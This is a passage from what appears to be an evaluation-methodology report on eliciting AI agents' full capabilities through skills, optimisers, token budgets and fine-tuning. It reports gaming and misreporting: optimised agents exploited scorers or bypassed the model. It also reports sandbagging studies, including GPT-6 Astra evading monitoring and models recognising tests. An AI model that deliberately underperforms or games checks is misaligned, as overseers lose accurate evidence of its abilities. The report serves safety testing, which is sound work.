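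The 180 runs do not test any of this, because every run used the same tools. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation: the agent already passed 77.8% of attempts without guidance, so it had little room to improve. The normalised gain supports this explanation. Full guidance produced four of the ten possible additional passes (40%), compared with an average of 25.5% in SkillsBench. The estimate is very noisy, but it gives no sign that the benefit of skills had largely disappeared. To separate the two explanations, Chacko and colleagues propose an experiment on harder puzzles that varies both the feedback and the guidance.

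Feedback probably replaces some kinds of guidance better than others. Incalmo's comparison agent also had a command line that returned results within seconds, but still spent about half or more of its commands on irrelevant work. An agent can learn from an error message that a command failed, but not that attacking a particular machine won't help it reach its goal. Hugglestone and colleagues similarly found that documentation helped most on puzzles where the tools did not already suggest the right approach. On one puzzle that depended on timing, the agent failed all six attempts without the structured methods and passed three of six with them. It solved another within three minutes under every condition, because one of its tools did exactly what the puzzle required.

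*SecRespond* (2026) tests agents on defensive work, in which they investigate a computer after a break-in and plan the repairs. The agents tended to follow the trail from the first alert instead of checking the whole machine, and they got no feedback on what they had missed. The researchers wrote skills based on the routines of a professional incident-response team, leaving out file locations, expected findings and anything else specific to a test machine. Scores rose, particularly for planning, though the agents still made many of the same mistakes. The researchers describe this as a way to examine the upper bound of what procedural advice can achieve, but one team's skills give only a lower bound, since better skills might raise scores further.

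### How can a tester find the missing piece?

The difference between the two projects' results seems to come partly from what each agent lacked. The agents could not carry out a long attack without the Incalmo toolkit, which did much of that work for them. The puzzle agent already had good tools and feedback, so a written guide could help only on the few puzzles where it did not know which approach to take. Testers can read transcripts to find what an agent lacks.

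| What the agent lacks | What the transcripts show | What the tester can add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a method | It competently pursues an approach that cannot work | A skill that explains how to choose an approach |
| Knowledge of the target | It tries many unrelated things | A tool that surveys the target and records what it finds |
| Execution | It chooses the right step but gets the details wrong | A tested script or tool that performs the step |
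| Feedback | It makes a mistake and carries on as if the step had worked | A program that checks each result |

Transcripts can be ambiguous, so it also helps to give the agent one missing piece of information and see what changes. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on 1,148 simulated networks. Four models attempted each network with three levels of information about the target, none of which included instructions for exploiting its flaws. The middle level helped only slightly more than the lowest. The highest level named the services to target and their known flaws, and it raised success substantially for all four models. This suggests that much of their difficulty had been in working out where to attack. Other difficulties remained, since success at the highest level still fell by about 10 points as the researchers enlarged the surrounding network.

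A list of one network's flaws cannot go into a best-case skill because it gives away part of the answer, but it is useful as a diagnostic. If the agent does much better with the list, the tester can build or find a tool that produces such a list for any network, then test the agent with that tool on held-out tasks.

Testing one addition at a time can also mislead, because an agent may lack several things at once. In the Incalmo ablations, every model still failed on every network when given the two services without the broad tasks. When the models also had the broad tasks, the same services let each model succeed on one to five more networks. A tester who had tried the services first might have discarded them. Tools and skills that seem useless alone are therefore worth retesting whenever the tester removes a different obstacle.

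## Are skills written by people the strongest available?

Skills written by people are often not the strongest available. In October 2026, researchers reported that a model's pass rate on 83 SkillsBench tasks was 60.7% with skills found by automated search, compared with 56.4% with the benchmark's human-curated skills and 45.5% with no skills. The human-curated skills still did better in several domains, including cybersecurity. Some other reported gains from automated search disappeared when researchers checked them on new tasks.

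### How the search works

The chemist in the spectrometer example read the agent's failures, wrote instructions and tested them. A program can run the same cycle many times:

1. Start from a draft skill, which may be a single line.
2. Have the agent attempt a batch of training tasks with the draft, and score each attempt.
3. Give the transcripts and scores to a model that looks for recurring mistakes and revises the skill (the optimiser).
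4. Run the agent with the revised skill on separate selection tasks.
5. Keep the revision if the selection score improves, and otherwise return to the previous version.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then measure the final skill on held-out tasks.

A model that writes a skill only once, as in the SkillsBench test of self-written skills, gets no feedback from an agent's use of it. It therefore can't correct a wrong unit or revise a file that the agent ignored.

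*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds restraints to this cycle. Its optimiser analyses failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, so that one odd transcript doesn't become a rule. It can make at most four edits per step, and it receives a list of earlier edits that failed. A revision is accepted only if it scores higher than the current skill on the selection tasks. The table shows held-out scores for GPT-5.5, called directly rather than through an agent product such as Codex.

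| Benchmark | No skill | Human-written | Written once by a model | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 41.8% | 72.9% | 43.2% | 80.7% |
| Questions about office documents | 33.1% | 66.9% | 51.7% | 72.1% |
| Research-level mathematics | 37.6% | 38.4% | 40.0% | 66.9% |
| Questions about search results | 77.7% | 81.8% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Questions about scanned documents | 78.8% | 90.1% | 89.6% | 91.2% |
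| Household tasks in a text game | 83.6% | 91.8% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Average | 58.8% | 73.7% | 66.5% | 82.3% |

SkillOpt had the best or joint best score in all 52 comparisons, across seven models and three ways of running them. However, the human-written skills it was compared with were fairly weak. They were 145 to 516 tokens long, less than half the median length of a public SKILL.md. The optimised skills reached 379 to 1,995 tokens after one to four accepted edits.

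Some of the rules the optimiser learned were about the scoring. One rule was that the agent should write finished values into a spreadsheet, even when the task mentioned formulas, because the checking program read the values. The search also needed many scored examples. The spreadsheet score was 47.5% with one training task and 78.0% with the full training set.

### Where people were still ahead

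Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the 60.7% result in *Skill∞*. They used GPT-6 Luna in Codex as both the agent and the optimiser. For each task, the optimiser started from a generic template and could try up to four revisions. A separate session of the model reviewed each revision and rejected any that made no real change or that the agent never opened.

The optimiser's own procedure was also a skill, and the optimiser had revised it on a few practice searches before the main experiment. With the unrevised procedure, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with the human-curated skills.

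| Domain | Tasks | No skills | Human-curated | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media production | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Office work | 14 | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
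| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |

The agent attempted each task five times, so the overall lead over human-curated skills is 18 extra passes in 415 attempts. Thirteen of those 18 come from the five mathematics tasks. Without those tasks, the lead shrinks to about 1.3 percentage points.

In cybersecurity, the optimised skills did no better than no skills, but there were only seven tasks and the result varied with the setup. Skills written by people scored 11 points higher than Skill∞'s with the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna, while Skill∞'s scored three points higher with GPT-6 Luna in a different harness, OpenCode.

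The two kinds of skill also helped with different tasks. There were 19 tasks that the agent never passed without skills or with human-curated ones, but with optimised skills it passed 30.5% of its attempts at them. On another group of tasks, which it never passed without skills but passed at least 40% of the time with human-curated ones, its pass rate with optimised skills was only 29.2%. A tester who uses only one kind of skill will probably miss part of what the model can do.

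During the search, the optimiser could read the training tasks' checking programs and reference solutions as well as the scores. In one case, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene. It exported all 60 individual parts correctly, but a file that combined several of them failed the check. The optimiser looked at how the reference solution grouped and positioned the parts, then wrote those rules and an export script into the skill. The agent went from failing every test attempt to passing all five. An outsider with no solved examples would have had to work out the rules some other way, so they may not be able to reach the 60.7%.

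Few people would find the computing too expensive. An average search used 66,000 output tokens and 8.7 million input tokens, most of which were repeated text that the provider had already stored. Improving the optimiser's procedure cost about as much as eleven searches, but it only had to be done once.

More searching might have raised the scores further. Tao and colleagues varied the number of revisions on a subset of tasks, chosen because the search had already helped on them. The agent passed 12.5% of attempts without skills, 47.5% after the optimiser tried one revision and 82.5% after it tried eight. The results are weak evidence about other tasks, but they suggest that four revisions were too few to find the best skill.

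### Simpler optimisers and better harnesses

In *SkillOpt-Lite*, Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) removed most of SkillOpt's restraints. They save each transcript as a file, and a coding agent searches the files for shared failures and then makes a small edit to the skill. They keep the edit only if it improves the score on separate tasks. This method beat their own runs of SkillOpt in most comparisons. With GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets, for example, it scored 79.4% and SkillOpt scored 61.5%.

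A pilot study suggests that the scoring step is the most important one to keep. A single round of edits without scoring beat the full SkillOpt procedure on two benchmarks but made the spreadsheet skill worse than the original.

The same method can edit the harness. On the spreadsheet benchmark, Shen and colleagues report these scores for a small model and a much larger one:

| What they optimised | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.5 |
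|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting skill) | 29.9% | 37.4% |
| Skill only, with SkillOpt | 51.6% | 76.2% |
| Skill only, with SkillOpt-Lite | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Harness and skill | 77.6% | 85.8% |

With a better harness and skill, the small model slightly outscored the larger one running in the basic harness with a SkillOpt skill. The larger model scored higher again once it had the same improvements. In one fairly simple change, the new harness interrupted the small model when it kept repeating itself after a tool failed, and had it try again with less reasoning. A tester who optimised the small model's skill but not its harness would have underestimated the model by 11 points.

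*AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, November 2026) had ordinary coding agents improve a second agent, which ran GPT-5.4-mini, without a fixed search procedure. The coding agents were given some training tasks, a budget of $5, $10 or $25, and permission to change anything about the second agent. The second agent's average score on spreadsheets was 69.4%, compared with the 42.9% that Yang and colleagues had reported for a human-written skill. On the office documents, it was 53.9%, compared with 45.9%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies' scores for the unimproved model differed by about ten points on the office documents.

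Extra guidance for the coding agents made no consistent difference, and the $25 runs scored only three points higher on average than the $5 runs. An amateur with a coding agent, $5 and a set of tasks with known answers could therefore attempt this kind of search.

Two of the gains had little to do with the model's ability. In the household game, nearly every coding agent replaced the model with a fixed program, which scored 99.8%. On the mathematics benchmark, most of them found a way to answer some questions from the structure of the answer choices, without calling the model. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions don't make the agent better in general. A tester should therefore read what the optimiser changed before treating the score as a measure of the model.

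### Why is the best of many scores too high?

Suppose an optimiser makes ten revisions of a skill that change only its punctuation. The agent's true pass rate is 50% with every version, and the tester tries each one on 20 selection tasks. Chance alone will give some versions nine passes and others twelve. The highest of the ten scores will average about 67%, so the search will seem to have raised the pass rate by 17 points, but the winning version will still average 50% on new tasks. With 200 selection tasks, the highest score would average only about 55%.

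*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in SkillOpt and two other optimisers, using three benchmarks of long tasks and two models. Every search started from the same public, hand-written skill, which tells the agent to check its work before saying it has finished. The optimisers produced 16 new skills. On held-out tasks, these scored an average of 0.1 points higher than the original and used about 16% more input tokens.

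The gains reported on the optimisers' development tasks were much larger. To find out how much of these gains luck could explain, Zhou and colleagues simulated each search with candidates identical to the starting skill. For the nine skills learned with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the simulations matched or exceeded the reported gain 25% to 94% of the time, depending on the skill. The development sets had at most 30 tasks, and one had nine. A rule that accepts any higher score would have accepted an unchanged skill 24% to 41% of the time.

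Part of the apparent gain came from an unlucky starting score, because the SkillOpt and GEPA searches with DeepSeek all measured progress from the original skill's lowest-scoring development run. When the researchers drew the starting score at random instead, the gains on one benchmark were then unlikely to be due to luck, but the held-out results were still no better.

Search did help on business workflows when the starting skill was nearly empty. Two optimisers that started from the words "Solve the task." raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 25.0% to 43.3% and 44.4%, above the 37.2% it got with the hand-written skill. Neither optimiser improved the score on customer-service tasks.

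The studies' different starting points may explain much of their disagreement. Yang and colleagues mostly began with very short skills, and Tao and colleagues began with a generic template and produced a separate skill for each task. Zhou and colleagues began with a competent skill and looked for one improvement that would help across a whole benchmark, which is harder.

Yang and colleagues measured their gains on held-out tasks, so luck on the selection tasks cannot explain them. Their main results may still be a little high, because on three benchmarks they match the best scores from their experiments with different optimiser settings. The default settings scored 77.5% on spreadsheets, compared with 80.7% in the main results, and 61.3% on mathematics, compared with 66.9%. Both default scores are still well above those for human-written skills.

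The choice of tasks can also change which skills perform better. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills its agent created for itself outperformed human-written ones, 85.2% to 81.2%, on the tasks that the agent's skills successfully covered. Over all 75 tasks, the human-written skills did better, 59.7% to 53.4%.

A tester can reduce the problem by accepting a revision only if its gain repeats in a second run. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, this rule accepted only 6% to 17% of unchanged skills but 55% to 94% of revisions that truly solved two more development tasks.

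### What if nobody scores the revisions?

A model can also revise a skill without running it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models do this to SkillsBench's expert-written skills. Each model received only the skill and a one-sentence topic, with instructions to find problems and improve the text. It then revised its own version, for 30 rounds in all. The average pass rate fell from 40.2% to 25.7%, with 7.1 points of that drop coming in the first round.

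To see what the skills had lost, the researchers split each original into items such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code. They also had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's. Items that appeared in all ten had an 84.2% chance of surviving the 30 rounds, compared with 23.1% for items that appeared in none. The rewriting had mostly removed what the expert knew and the model would not have written by itself.

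Guo and colleagues then put some of the lost items back. Restoring the items that only the expert had supplied raised the SkillsBench pass rate from 25.7% to 34.5%, while restoring the other lost items raised it to 30.1%. This is good evidence that the missing expertise caused much of the decline. A tester who asks a model to tidy or shorten an expert's skill should therefore keep the original and test both.

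They also found a way to improve a skill without a scorer. They marked the items that appeared in none of the model's ten versions and added a note telling the agent to follow them as written. This raised the pass rate by an average of 4.8 points, with gains for all six models. The method takes little enough work to try on any expert-written skill.

### Would an outsider have a scorer?

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where a program can reliably score the result. Some harmful tasks meet that condition. For example, someone planning a network intrusion can set up a practice network and check whether the agent reaches the target. Other tasks give slow or ambiguous feedback, which would make it hard to use an optimiser that needs dozens of scored attempts. A laboratory procedure may take weeks, and if it fails, it may be unclear which instruction was wrong.

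An evaluator without access to the real tests may be able to build a substitute for them. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a task and access to public documents but hides the real tests. The model writes a skill, then writes its own tests based on facts it can look up, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. It revises the skill for up to three rounds.

| SkillsBench pass rate | No skill | OpenSkill | Human-written |
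|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 25.5% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 25.0% | 42.1% | 44.8% |

The model's tests covered 88.9% of what the real tests checked, so an outsider without the official scorer can still get most of the benefit of a human-written skill, at least on tasks like these. But a program can check the outcome of every SkillsBench task, and public documents often describe what a correct result looks like. Yan and colleagues' results may not carry over to tasks without such a standard for correct results.

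An outsider could also optimise a skill on a related task that does have a scorer, but the evidence that such skills transfer is mixed. Yang and colleagues optimised a skill on one set of olympiad mathematics problems, and it raised scores on another set by 1.3 to 3.7 points. When Zhou and colleagues moved six skills between less similar benchmarks, five scored 2.5 to 9.3 points below the original hand-written skill.

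Testing only human-written skills can therefore understate what an agent can do, particularly for an actor who can score practice attempts. For such an actor, the tester should run a search that starts from the best human-written skill and can also change the harness, then compare the result with the original on development tasks before freezing either. The optimiser should get only the feedback that the actor could obtain, because reading a private answer key may make the score too high for that actor. The score may be too low if the tester skips the search because the official test has no automatic scorer. Where neither the tester nor the actor could score an attempt, expert-written skills are probably the best available, and the tester has to rely on asking more experts.

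## What can raise performance beyond better skills?

An agent with excellent skills can still score below what an outsider could get from it. The tester may stop the agent too early, or leave its weights unchanged when the outsider could retrain it. The model may also be underperforming on purpose. Stopping too early is the easiest of these problems to fix. In one simulated cyber attack, agents got up to 59% further when AISI let them process ten times as much text.

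### A larger token budget

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* evaluates seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens gave gains of up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

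Progress grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. The newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens. A 59% gain would take it to about 15.6 steps at 100 million, which is about 1.7 more steps per doubling.

Later models finished the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model AISI tested has finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish it.

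Extra tokens help much less on some other tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The table shows the gains from raising the token budget from the largest that published tests typically use to the largest that the researchers tried.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain in points | Models still improving at the end |
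|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Three of six |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
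| AISI's hacking puzzles | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

To decide whether a model was still improving, the researchers looked at the last doubling of its budget:

rate = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The rate is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they called a curve flat if its rate was below 1. For example, a model that scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 60.2% at 10 million has a rate of 0.2 / 0.301, or about 0.7, which counts as flat. If it had scored 60.5% at 10 million, the rate would be about 1.7 and the curve would still be rising.

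Performance can level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens, but only when they used the budget for a single long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget among ten attempts and counted the best one, the average pass rate rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. An outsider would benefit from this only if they could tell which of the ten medical answers was best.

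Feedback matters for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent resubmit its answer raised its success rate by 25.2 points when the harness showed whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it did not. As in an automated search for skills, the agent should get only the feedback that the threat actor would have.

All these runs used one simple harness without best-case skills, and McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound. The flat curves therefore show where this setup stopped improving, and a better-equipped agent might have kept improving.

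### How the budget changes the time horizon

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take and usually sets the reliability at 80%. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, meaning it would succeed about 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

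A larger token budget can increase a model's measured time horizon several times over. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. As of May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is probably an extrapolation beyond the tasks the agents attempted.

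The effect is so large because longer tasks need more tokens. Across cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needed scaled with human completion time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those attempts count as failures. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

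A larger token budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

AISI still uses the smaller budget to track progress over time, because without that limit the newest models pass too many of the tasks for anyone to calculate a time horizon for them. That makes sense for comparing models, but a tester estimating a ceiling needs the largest budget the threat actor could afford.

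### Context compaction

An agent can't use a budget of 100 million tokens without some way of managing its memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the smallest window in the study by McFadyen and colleagues was 200,000 tokens. The harness resends the agent's working text to the model for every action, and those tokens count towards the budget each time. If that text averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 10 million allows about 100 actions and a budget of 100 million allows about 1,000. Long before the thousandth action, the full record of the agent's work will no longer fit in the window.

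Context compaction replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues set their harness to do this when the text passed 130,000 tokens. OpenAI reports that compaction improves GPT-5.5's performance on the company's simulated networks, so a tester whose harness lacks it will underestimate the model.

If the agent opened a skill early in a long attempt, compaction may also leave some of the skill's instructions out of the summary. The tester should check in the transcripts whether the agent still follows the procedure after a compaction, and have the harness reload the skill if it doesn't.

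Even with good memory, an agent may use a large token budget badly. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on fourteen open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens each, and found that the systems kept improving, but by less and less. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models, and found that on harder tasks they used extra tokens to refine their original strategy instead of finding a better one. A skill can supply the better strategy, so a larger budget doesn't fully substitute for a skill.

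### Changing the weights

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much post-training and better tools could each improve a model's performance. Post-training is the later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, among other things. METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, web research and repairing servers. In similarly simple harnesses, the model passed about 5% of the tasks before post-training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 passed about 30%. METR put the gain from post-training at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

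METR then gave the released model better prompts and more tools, along with a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The pass rate rose by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

An outsider who fine-tunes a released model is unlikely to gain 26 points, because the developer has already done the post-training. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26-point gap may be an overestimate. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while AISI's were still improving at 50 million.

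OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is a better guide to what a skilled adversary could add to a finished model. Wallace and colleagues gave the model two kinds of further training. One made it stop refusing harmful requests, and the other improved its performance in biology and cybersecurity, with practice using a web browser or a command line. They used the professional-level hacking exercises only for the final test.

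The fine-tuned model beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, another model with public weights. It remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though some of the training targeted that weakness.

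Part of the improvement came from the model becoming more willing to answer, not more capable. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so any training that made it comply would have raised the score sharply. To measure what extra training in the subject adds, a tester should first measure a version of the model that no longer refuses.

Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic gains, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the same general kind. They also tried using a larger budget to have many copies of the model answer each question, then taking the most common answer. This did not help on the two biology tests where they reported it.

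A threat actor who subscribes to a hosted model with no fine-tuning service can't change its weights, so testing the model without fine-tuning gives a fair picture of what that actor could do. If the weights are public, or the actor might steal them, the tester should also test a fine-tuned version with the best skills.

Skills can sometimes achieve as much as fine-tuning. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, play household tasks in a text game and turned its successful attempts into skills. On new games, the skills raised its pass rate by 32.6 points when the prompt contained a poorly matched example and by 8.2 points when the example was well matched. In a separate study, fine-tuning the same model on its own attempts added 13.7 points. The comparison is rough because the setups differed and Chalef and colleagues work for Zep AI, which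 sells automatically written skills. It also doesn't show what skills and fine-tuning would achieve together.

### Models that hold back

A model that is sandbagging may ignore a good skill or follow it badly on purpose. Researchers train models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then test which methods can recover it without the password. They know what the model can do, so they can tell how much of the ability each method recovers.

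*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, compared several methods on two kinds of these models, one designed to be harder to unlock.

| Method | Multiple-choice questions | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the ability in both kinds of model | Failed on the harder kind |
| Steering (changing the model's internal activity as it runs) | Failed | Failed on the harder kind |
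| Fine-tuning | – | Recovered the ability even in the harder kind |

Combining methods also seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it. The coding result should concern anyone who relies on skills, because a skill reaches the model as text in its prompt. If prompting can't recover an ability, a better-written skill may not either.

Fine-tuning doesn't always require much data. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, even when they covered only part of the subject. A few examples can't teach a model much, so a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the ability. Rewarding good answers during training often recovered the ability without demonstrations, but less reliably.

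These successes may not carry over to a model that holds back for reasons of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also recovered hidden abilities through training, but warns that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that success with an easily unlocked test model reflects the weakness of the model more than the strength of the method.

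Testers have also looked for sandbagging in models that weren't trained to do it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI's system card reports that the model still answered every question correctly in two versions of one test. In another, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind.

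However, GPT-5.5 often seemed to know that it was being tested. In the test with the 50% incentive, 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs of this, compared with none when the incentive was absent. In some samples, the model explicitly called it a sandbagging test. It may have answered honestly because it had no tendency to sandbag, or because it recognised a test designed to catch it. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, so they are only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 would do its best in a test of hacking ability.

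Results also differ between models. Apollo Research's list of its assessments, *Scheming research*, includes evidence of sandbagging in a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection in adversarial tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. A tester therefore has to check each new model for sandbagging rather than rely on a good result from the previous one.

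### Does a skill's value depend on the budget?

A skill that helps with a large token budget may be useless or harmful with a small one, because following it takes tokens. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents with skills used 1.91 times as many tokens on average, though the median was 1.09 times. On one task, a skill raised the pass rate by 14.3 points but multiplied token use by 22.

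Other skills save tokens by helping the agent avoid false starts. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), model-written skills often reduced the total cost because agents needed fewer turns. Running agents with human-written skills cost slightly more than running them with no skill but gave much higher accuracy.

Suppose a tester crosses two skills with three budgets and gets these invented pass rates:

| Skill set | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 100 million |
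|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Short list of tips | 40% | 50% | 62% |
| Long procedure with checks | 15% | 55% | 80% |

The tips raise the score by 20 points at the smallest budget but only 2 at the largest, where the agent has time to discover most of them itself. The long procedure lowers the score by 5 points at the smallest budget, because the agent rarely finishes it, but raises it by 20 at the larger ones. A tester who chose between the skills at 1 million tokens and then ran the winner at 100 million would report 62% instead of 80%. The safest approach is to choose the skills at the final test's budget.

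A real version of this test would use held-out tasks and several attempts for each combination. As McFadyen and colleagues did, the tester could run each attempt up to the largest budget and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. This gives the score at every smaller budget without separate runs, provided the agent doesn't know its budget. An agent that knows it has only a million tokens might choose a quicker method, so the tester should also run some attempts with the smaller limit stated. If the threat actor could change the weights, the tester would repeat the whole grid with a fine-tuned model, since a different skill may work best.

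No published study appears to have tested best-case skills across a wide range of token budgets in this way. Chalef and colleagues came closest in a different part of their study, where they tested three models with and without skills at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The table shows how many points the skills added for one of them, GPT-6 Luna.

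| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating simulated apps through code) | 18.8 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office operations) | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| τ³-bench (bank customer service) | 8.5 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

On AppWorld, the normalised gain from skills stayed close to 60% for GPT-6 Luna at all three effort levels, which means the skills removed about the same share of the remaining failures each time. The gain in percentage points shrank as effort rose because the pass rate without skills climbed from 68.5% to 91.4%, leaving little room for improvement. The pattern was different for Claude Haiku 5.5 on the bank tasks, where it gained most from skills at medium effort.

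Setting a model to low reasoning effort doesn't cap the total tokens it uses, because it can still take as many actions as the benchmark allows. The skills came from a stronger model's successful attempts at the same tasks, so the main results don't show how well they would work on held-out tasks.

In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested web agents that wrote skills or notes for themselves as they worked through a series of tasks. A plain agent that could take up to 15 steps per task, instead of 10, did better on average with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it passed 44.8% of tasks using about 74,000 tokens each, while the other agents passed 39% to 41% using 83,000 to 107,000. This isn't evidence against best-case skills, because an agent given skills written before the test doesn't use tokens to write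 them during it. But it suggests that testers should let an agent without skills use the tokens it saves to take more steps.

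## Can strong skills make a model look more dangerous than it is?

A test with best-case skills overstates a model's danger if a skill gives away the answer, a tool does most of the task, the agent tricks the scoring program, or the threat actor could never have written or found the skill. Before reviewers removed the trickery, it alone had roughly doubled one model's measured time horizon.

### When the skill supplies the scoring rules

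SkillsBench's leak check can miss a skill that tells the agent how the checking program will mark the work. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) compared the benchmark's prompts, skills and checking programs and found three tasks where the program enforced a rule or definition that appeared in the skill but not in the prompt.

One of these tasks requires calculating a distance from earthquake data, and the program accepts only answers within 10 metres of its own. The prompt doesn't specify a map projection. Three ways of measuring gave 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres for the same earthquake, and only the one specified in the skill passed. Another task requires a spreadsheet with formulas. Zhang and Long submitted two copies with identical formulas, one of which also stored the calculated results. That copy passed all six checks, while the other passed three.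 The instruction to store the results is in the skill but not in the prompt.

The three tasks gained 68 points on average. They made up 4% of the comparisons in the public data that Zhang and Long analysed, but accounted for 17% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain falls from 17.6 points to 15.3.

An outsider with a real goal has no such program to satisfy, so part of that gain is irrelevant to them. The size of that part is unclear because storing a spreadsheet's results is also good practice. Zhang and Long propose adding the missing rule to the prompt and running the agent again with and without the skill. Any gain that remains would come from the procedure. They have published the revised prompts but have not yet run agents on them.

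Answers can also leak through the test environment. In RAND's tests of coding agents, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on another model's earlier progress on the same target. A tester who doesn't reset the target between attempts may credit the second model with the first one's work.

### When the tool does the work

The Incalmo researchers built some of their tools with the test networks in mind. In AGL-SKILL, the coding agents replaced the model with a fixed program in a household game. Anyone with that program would get the same result, so the score is real but gives almost no information about the model.

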